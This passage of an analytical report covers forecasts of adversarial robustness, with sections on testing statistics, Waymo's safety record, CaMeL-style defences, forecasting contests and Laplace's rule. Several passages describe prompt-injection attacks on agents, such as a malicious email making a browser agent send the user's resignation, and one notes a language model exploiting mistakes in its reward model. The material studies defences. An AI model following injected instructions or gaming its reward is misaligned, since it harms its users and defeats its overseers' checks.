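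Even this range leaves out the possibility that nobody finds a remedy, because all four histories are of problems that were eventually solved. Phishing has persisted since the 1990s because people have to read messages from strangers and act on some of them. Companies filter out most of the deceptive emails and require a second check before large payments, but the cause remains. An assistant that reads its user's email is in much the same position as the people who receive phishing emails. If its weakness follows the same course, it will remain indefinitely, and developers will only be able to make attacks rarer and less harmful, as David C expects.

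## From a robust method to robust systems in use

Even if researchers published a robust training method tomorrow, people might wait years for products they could depend on. Developers would still have to show that a product using the method fails rarely enough, which can take longer than building it, and then persuade customers and regulators to accept it. But developers can sometimes build a dependable system around a model that isn't robust, so a useful product may arrive before the method does.

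### How much testing it takes to prove a low failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* trials and no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run very unlikely, say less than 5%. The largest value left satisfies

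(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in 1,000, but not that it is any lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The rule gives much shorter distances for commoner events:

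| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, and a good car could still fail the test by bad luck. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

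Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites similar figures from companies for related questions, 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, but objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The rule of three avoids this problem because it uses the exact chance of a clean run.

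Language models are much quicker to test than cars, since a developer can run millions of trials in a day. But the rule works only if the trials resemble the inputs the system will meet in use, and an attacker deliberately chooses unusual ones. If one input in a billion makes a model fail, three million random tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the tester can correctly conclude that the model fails on fewer than one in a million inputs of that kind. But an attacker who has found one of the bad inputs can send it repeatedly, and the model will fail each time.

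More random testing is a poor solution, because the tester would need three billion trials for a 95% chance of finding even one bad input, and fixing that input would leave the others. A lack of failures in ordinary use is therefore good evidence that a system is robust to ordinary conditions, but very weak evidence that it is robust to attack.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a machine learning system that had to become reliable before people could use it. Their developers expected this to take much less time than it did. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped investing in the company developing the technology.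 In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, nearly always with a trained person ready to take over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's date and only in part of Phoenix. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), the company passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023.

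Waymo's total mileage without a human driver has since risen about fivefold a year, reaching 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The service operates in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The early promises overestimated progress in the first decade, and extrapolating from that slow decade would have badly underestimated the next few years.

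The safety record is good. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, estimated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |

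Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for every company because some don't publish how far their cars have driven.

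The reduction varies by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 rather than 169). These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and better software can prevent only some of the crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind.

Even 271.3 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than that total. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also pools results from many versions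 of its software. In 2026 the company reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so collecting 275 million miles on a single version would take well over a year.

The comparison is also limited to conditions the cars have met, and it covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

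California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every market, its second freeway halt in California that year. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on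 a remedy.

A software update doesn't always fix such a fault. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the federal regulator began to examine whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In all these cases a temporary signal, such as a cone, a hand or a bus's stop arm, overrides what the road normally allows. These are examples of distribution shift, and the faults persisted after hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

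Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff, who assisted them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The safety record therefore reflects the whole system, including the people who handle some of the cases that confuse the software and the company's decisions to keep cars off roads where they have failed. Waymo could offer driverless taxis without software that could drive anywhere, so a forecast of when such software would exist would have been a poor guide to when people could hail one.

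### Keeping instructions apart from data

Developers of language-model agents can use similar precautions. They can limit what the agent is allowed to do, ask the user to confirm risky actions, and prevent untrusted text from controlling what the agent does next.

The best-known design of the last kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and a team including Carlini and Tramèr proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a plumber's latest quote in the inbox and forward it to the landlord. CaMeL would deal with the request like this:

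1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: search the inbox, pick out the quote, look up the landlord's address, send the message. This model never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as which attachment is the quote, the interpreter passes the text to a second language model. This "quarantined" model can return an answer but can't use any tools.
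4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may see it. Anything it computes from that data carries the same labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If one of the emails contains hidden instructions to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads those instructions, and it cannot send anything.

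The policies in such systems usually follow two old rules from computer security, which *AgentArmor* (2025), a related design, applies to the record of an agent's actions. Let *C* be how confidential a piece of data or a destination is, and *I* how trustworthy it is. Data may flow from *a* to *b* only if

*C*(*a*) ≤ *C*(*b*) and *I*(*a*) ≥ *I*(*b*)

The condition on *C* keeps a bank statement out of a public message, and the condition on *I* prevents a payment from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's email.

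Debenedetti's team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent must complete office tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, so the loss of usefulness shrank considerably without any change in the robustness of the underlying models.

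CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it reports. An injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong attachment or a false price, and a summary of the inbox could contain a false notice, as with Dongol's fenced agent. CaMeL is also a poor fit for tasks whose plan depends on the text. A user who says "do what my manager's email asks" wants the agent to follow instructions in the email, which the design prevents. Someone must also write the policies, and overly strict ones will produce so many confirmation requests that users may stop reading them.

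Results from simplified versions are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) kept CaMeL's main principle, a policy based only on the user's request, but applied it as a gate on the commands an agent sends to its computer. The researchers tested this gate and Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, on five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither reduced the attackers' success rate by an amount distinguishable from chance. Progent also cut the agent's usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. The researchers warn that these findings apply to their own adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent. Even so, developers who borrow the idea without the complete design can't assume they also get the guarantee.

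Several other systems are similar to CaMeL. *CARI* (2026) explains that FIDES attaches security labels to the data an agent handles, and that IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments. Developers can add these systems without waiting for a robust model, but they usually have to rebuild the agent.

### Limiting the damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and training will not prevent every mistake, so the company also sets a maximum refund in software, which the worker cannot exceed even when deceived.

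The guidance recommends looking for pairs of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so although the developer can't remove every source from an agent that reads email, they can put a check in front of each sink. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside address. If it detects this, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

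OpenAI is sceptical of "AI firewalls", which screen incoming text for injections. The most effective attacks now resemble a con artist's deception more than a crude command. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine email about staff changes. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular request from the user. A filter would have to recognise that such a message was deceptive, often without knowing anything about the user's work.

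The approach has gaps. A check on outgoing data doesn't stop an agent from acting wrongly inside the user's own accounts, for example by deleting files, so each dangerous ability needs its own check. Confirmation works only if the user can recognise a bad request, and a user who has just read the same deceptive email may well approve it. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't report how often Safe Url catches the rest. It expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person does, but says using one may not be feasible or affordable for every application.

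### When a robust model is not worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies should not build robust models. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. For many applications, attacks are unlikely or the company has a cheaper protection that doesn't involve machine learning.

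They support this with a simple model of costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy a robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If a successful attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models are equally good when

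*z* = *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, *z* is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training.

Today's robust image classifiers are far from meeting that standard. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%. By this formula, a company should prefer the robust models only if at least about 6% of its pictures were attacks. The true figure is a little higher, because these models are much less accurate on altered pictures.

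The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

With the same 95% accuracy and 1% attack rate, a company could accept losing up to 8.7 points of accuracy if attacks cost ten times as much as ordinary mistakes, and up to 48 points if they cost 100 times as much. A ratio of 100 is plausible for a bank that approves loans, because an honest borrower may return money paid by mistake, whereas a criminal will have moved it abroad.

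The attack rate is also hard to treat as a constant, because attackers respond to what works. A weak model may face no attacks for years and then many in the week after somebody publishes an attack method, which leaves too little time to train a robust replacement. The argument is therefore strongest where a company has a second defence that doesn't depend on the model, such as phoning the vendor before paying a large invoice. It is weakest for an agent that reads messages from strangers all day and acts on them immediately.

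### What delays adoption

Even when a method or design works, the people responsible for dangerous equipment will want evidence before they rely on it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training data replace the written specification for a machine learning component, so engineers have to judge whether the data cover every situation the system will encounter.

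The same report, from a body that advises the US government, finds that methods for verifying neural networks are "orders of magnitude behind" the best models for machine vision and can't give meaningful guarantees for large language models. It adds that in many applications, a change in the weather matters more than small changes to pixels, and a simple limit on pixel changes can't describe it.

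Testing has gaps too. Machine learning researchers usually evaluate a model alone, mainly for accuracy, whereas safety engineers need to know how the complete machine behaves when the model is wrong. The National Academies describe racing drones that beat a Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human pilots after someone altered the track slightly. Anyone who tested the drones only on the original track would have rated them superhuman. The report concludes that combining machine learning and safety engineering will take a new engineering discipline, whose engineers would need training and agreed methods before they could certify much.

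Laws that require robustness depend on the same methods. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address. It sets no numerical threshold and leaves the details largely to technical standards. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, mainly because the standards were not ready. A legal deadline is weak evidence about when systems will be robust, since legislators can move it and a company can comply by meeting a modest standard.

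Customers may also refuse a safer product that does its job less well. The comparison in *PromptArmor* (2025) excluded a family of defences that train models to resist prompt injections, because the training had made the models so much worse at following instructions that they did poorly on AgentDojo even when nobody attacked them. An office using such an assistant would notice the lost work every day but would rarely notice the attacks it prevented.

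Old open-weight models will also stay in use, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. If users replaced half the remaining old copies every year, about 3% would still be in use after five years. Most of those would probably belong to people who had never updated them, but anyone who wanted a model with weak safeguards would have a reason to keep one.

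## What forecasters have predicted, and how well

Few people have published a forecast about robustness precise enough to score later. The main exception comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised in August 2021. The contest covered both robustness and capability, so we can compare how well forecasters did on each. Most other predictions are either probabilities without dates or claims that a complete solution will never come.

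### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to predict the best result on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for each result. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other three measured capability on competition mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), and video classification (Something Something v2).

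| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The robustness benchmark was the only one where progress was slower than they expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly.

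The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. The platform also limited how wide some of their distributions could be. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a prediction of the MATH score in 2026, with no such limits. In 2022, models already scored at about the 75th percentile of that prediction.

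One robustness question is too little evidence for a strong conclusion. The CIFAR-10 result fell within the forecasters' 90% range, so it was not a big surprise. If every result had been equally likely to land above or below its forecast, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that robustness alone fell short. That is suggestive, but people noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

Both large surprises were on language benchmarks, while results on the image and video benchmarks were within four points of the forecasts. The contest may therefore be better evidence about the sudden progress of language models than about a difference between capability and safety.

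How accurate the forecasts looked also depended on the deadline. Google released the model that scored 50.3% on MATH on the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier score was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, mathematics would also have fallen short of its forecast. The robustness record had stood at about 66% since October 2020, and it passed the forecast level in early 2023, less than a year after the deadline, when Wang and colleagues reached 70.7%.

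The forecasters were wrong about mathematics by much more. In 2021 they expected 21% accuracy on the MATH benchmark in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual June 2023 result was 69.6%, well above even the 2025 forecast. The robustness record rose to about 74% in 2024 and has hardly changed since. If it had kept rising at the rate of the previous four years, about two points a year, it would now be about 78%.

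### Whether the gap has lasted

Forecasters made new predictions in the summer of 2022, when they knew how badly they had underestimated language models. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was about 72.5%, still well below the actual result of 86.4%. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did much better. Both results fell well within Steinhardt's forecast distributions, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th.

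Specialist knowledge seems to have helped. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects) at first gave less than a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The score passed 55% a year early. The tournament's AI experts made closer forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, including some about AI benchmarks.

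In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for a set of 111 Metaculus questions about AI, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they often missed by a wide margin. In the 2021 contest, however, forecasters expected too much progress on robust accuracy, which is also a benchmark.

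More recent capability forecasts have been better, at least among people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI helped score a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a programming benchmark where the best model reached 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark where the best reached 82%. None of the survey's 11 questions was about robustness.

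Over a longer period, the forecasts still look too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but they reached 94% by September.

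Forecasters made their largest error on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd attributes several of the low forecasts to doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

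*2025 in AI predictions*, by contrast, finds that notable predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's capabilities, but warns that people who make such predictions tend to expect dramatic change. Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid much of that bias, so they are better evidence.

Capability forecasts have therefore mostly been too low since 2021, although the best forecasters have learned from their mistakes. We can't tell whether robustness forecasts have remained too high, because only one has been scored. Image classifiers have improved more slowly than a simple extrapolation would suggest, but jailbreaks for the best-protected language models have become harder to find than some specialists, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, expected. Slow progress on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean that all robustness research lags behind expectations.

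### FAR.AI's probabilities

FAR.AI has published the most explicit forecast for robustness as a whole. In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divided the future into three cases. It loosely defined AI systems as robust if nobody can practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

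| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The 20% rests on two hopes. A researcher might have an insight that greatly improves robustness, and such insights are hard to predict and so hard to rule out. Or robustness might improve gradually along with capability, if today's systems are easy to fool mainly because they understand so little. On that view, transformative AI is probably decades away, and many of the weaknesses will be gone by the time it arrives.

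The 45% estimate is based on the assumption that transformative AI will itself bring new resources. Once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable systems, spending on robustness could approach what companies now spend on information security, or even rival a national defence budget. AI could also make the research cheaper. Attackers would benefit too, but the essay cites cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with designers for decades before designers found ciphers that lasted.

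The argument for "never" is that progress in machine learning tends to improve attacks and defences together. A system built in 2040 would probably resist the attacks of 2020 but might still be vulnerable to those of 2040. Human intelligence isn't enough for robustness, since people sometimes lose their savings or even their lives to cults. The essay predicts success in narrow tasks, however. A program can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can exploit it.

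Converting these probabilities into dates requires a forecast for transformative AI. For someone who expected transformative AI in 2033, the table gives a 20% chance of a solution within ten years of the essay. Someone who expected it in 2070 should not simply apply the same 20% to a period almost five times as long. The essay says that people who expect transformative AI later will find an early solution more plausible.

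One of several objections readers raised when the essay appeared concerned its definition. An easily exploited system might pass the test because nobody tries to exploit it, and nobody could exploit an AI that had taken over the world. The forecast is about whether people could cause a catastrophe, but anyone judging it later would mostly see whether one had been caused.

Another reader questioned the use of transformative AI as the dividing line. Companies may gradually automate their work with vulnerable systems and repair only the weaknesses that attackers seem likely to exploit. The other weaknesses would accumulate until attackers became more capable or had more to gain. Serious harm could then begin well before transformative AI or long after it, and the three cases would not distinguish between these outcomes.

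The longest dispute was over whether AI safety needs robustness. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings to score answers. The essay warns that the language model may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. A critic replied that if people keep rating fresh answers, the reward model has to be accurate only for the answers the language model currently gives. The reply in the essay's defence was that people may not correct the mistakes fast enough, and that adversarial training, which works in a similar way, still leaves models vulnerable. If the critic is right, solving robustness matters less for safety, but a solution is no more likely to arrive soon.

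The strongest safeguards have improved along with capability since 2023, which gives some reason to raise the 20%. This matches the more hopeful of the essay's two routes to an early solution. But transformative AI also looks closer now than it did to most forecasters in 2023, which leaves less time to solve the problem first.

### Predictions that robustness will never be complete

Some developers no longer expect a complete solution to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for its user.

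OpenAI made the prediction while announcing a security update. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulation, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before its final attempt. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found.

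OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Its stated goal is for people to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". A careful colleague can still fall for a good deception, so OpenAI could reach this goal without a full solution. Its prediction rules out only a full solution and leaves open when an agent might be as hard to deceive as a person.

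Outside experts have also been pessimistic. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He thinks automated attacks will find obvious failures but won't settle whose instructions an agent should follow. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion from the way language models process text.

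These opinions carry some weight because OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic. But they are not independent, since they all rest on the fact that current models don't separate instructions from data. A prediction of "never" is also hard to score because it can only be proved wrong.

### A forecast from the record alone

A forecaster who distrusts all these opinions can start from the number of years that researchers have tried and failed. Suppose that a solution has the same unknown chance *p* of arriving in any year, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* years without a solution is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + *m* years it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). So if *n* years have passed without a solution, the chance that another *m* will do the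 same is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

and the chance of a solution within *m* years is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

A form of Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a solution from how long the problem has gone unsolved. If we count from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in images, 13 years have passed, and the chance of a solution in the next ten is 10/24, or about 42%. If we count from the first work on spam filters in 2004, 22 years have passed, and the chance is 10/33, or about 30%.

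The rule gives an even chance of a solution by 2040 if we count from the later starting date, and by 2049 if we count from the earlier one. Both dates are very uncertain. Counting from 2013, the rule gives a 10% chance of a solution within about the next year and a half, and a 10% chance that it will take more than another 126 years.

The starting assumption is too optimistic. It implies that in 2013, before anyone had tried, there was a 50% chance of a solution within a year. Hard research problems are rarely solved that quickly. If we start with a 10% chance for the first year, the rule becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + 9), and the ten-year chance falls from 42% to 31%.

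Calendar years are also a poor measure of research effort, so we can apply the same rule to effort instead, with one unit equal to the average yearly effort from 2013 to 2026. If researchers do twice that much each year, the next decade contains 20 units, and the chance of a solution is 20/34, or 59%. If they do half the average, it contains 5 units, and the chance is 5/19, or 26%. Both are possible, since many researchers have moved from images to language models. These figures assume that each unit of effort is equally likely to succeed, although researchers have presumably tried the easiest ideas already.

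The formula also assumes that a solution will come eventually. If we accept FAR.AI's 35% for "never" and apply Laplace's rule to the remaining 65%, the ten-year chance falls to 27%. It falls further if we treat the years of failure as evidence about whether a solution exists. Suppose that in 2013 we gave a 10% chance that no solution exists. If one does exist, the probability of 13 years of failure under Laplace's assumptions was 1/14. The failures then raise the chance that no solution exists to 61%, and the chance of finding one in the next decade is 16%.

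| Assumption | Chance by 2036, counting from 2013 | Counting from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 42% | 30% |
| 10% chance of success in the first year | 31% | 24% |
| Half the past average effort | 26% | 18% |
| Twice the past average effort | 59% | 47% |
| Effort grows 20% a year, past and future | 84% | 83% |
| 35% chance now that a solution never comes | 27% | 20% |
| 10% chance at the start that none exists | 16% | 9% |

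The starting date hardly matters if effort grows quickly, because little of the total work then happens in the early years. Otherwise it matters about as much as several of the other assumptions. Forecasters who agree on every fact about the record can still get almost any answer from 9% to 84%, depending on the assumptions they choose.

The rule gives an even stranger result for prompt injection. Because that problem got its name only four years ago, the rule puts the chance of a solution in the next ten years at 10/15, or 67%. Laplace's rule therefore gives the highest probability of a solution to the problem that OpenAI and others expect never to solve completely. The rule uses only the length of the record and leaves out what researchers have learned about why the problem is hard.

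### Why better forecasts are hard to make

Laplace's rule needs a clear yes or no for each year, and for robustness that answer depends on which of the four criteria one chooses. Dongol's fenced email agent already counts as a success against leaks if the criterion is a mathematical guarantee, but no system has yet succeeded if it is human-level accuracy on CIFAR-10. People who agree about every experiment could therefore still disagree about whether the record contains 13 failures.

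Other problems are a limited guide to when machine learning will be reliably robust, because few are comparable. Finding a remedy took between six and 52 years for the four from computer security, and those four exclude problems that nobody has solved.

Insights are hard to predict even in fields where forecasters have plenty of data. One model raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% on a single day, and a smooth trend fitted the week before would have missed the jump. Robustness could jump similarly.

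The timeline also depends on how fast AI improves, because AI may do much of the research. Suppose AI agents raise research effort to ten times its past average for the next decade. Laplace's rule, counting from 2013, then gives an 88% chance of a solution instead of 42%. A forecaster who gives this increase a 50% chance would get 65% overall, and one who gives it a 10% chance would get 46%. Better attacks could cancel some of the gain. A robustness forecast therefore depends partly on a forecast of AI capability, which can be far off. The researchers surveyed in 2024 seem to have been wrong about mathematics by almost three decades.

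People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini asked readers to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. One question asked how well an AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027, and the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. A range of a few years for robustness would also be overconfident, because the date shifts so much with each assumption.

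AI systems might eventually make better forecasts than people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. But the organisers could check the outcomes of those questions within months, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about robustness in 2040.

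Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how well these programs will do on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A useful robustness forecast consists largely of answers to such questions, including how much sooner robustness would arrive if automated research increased tenfold. Forecasters would learn faster from annual questions with fixed tests, such as what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected model. They have improved at predicting mathematics and exam scores partly because they could check their errors each year.
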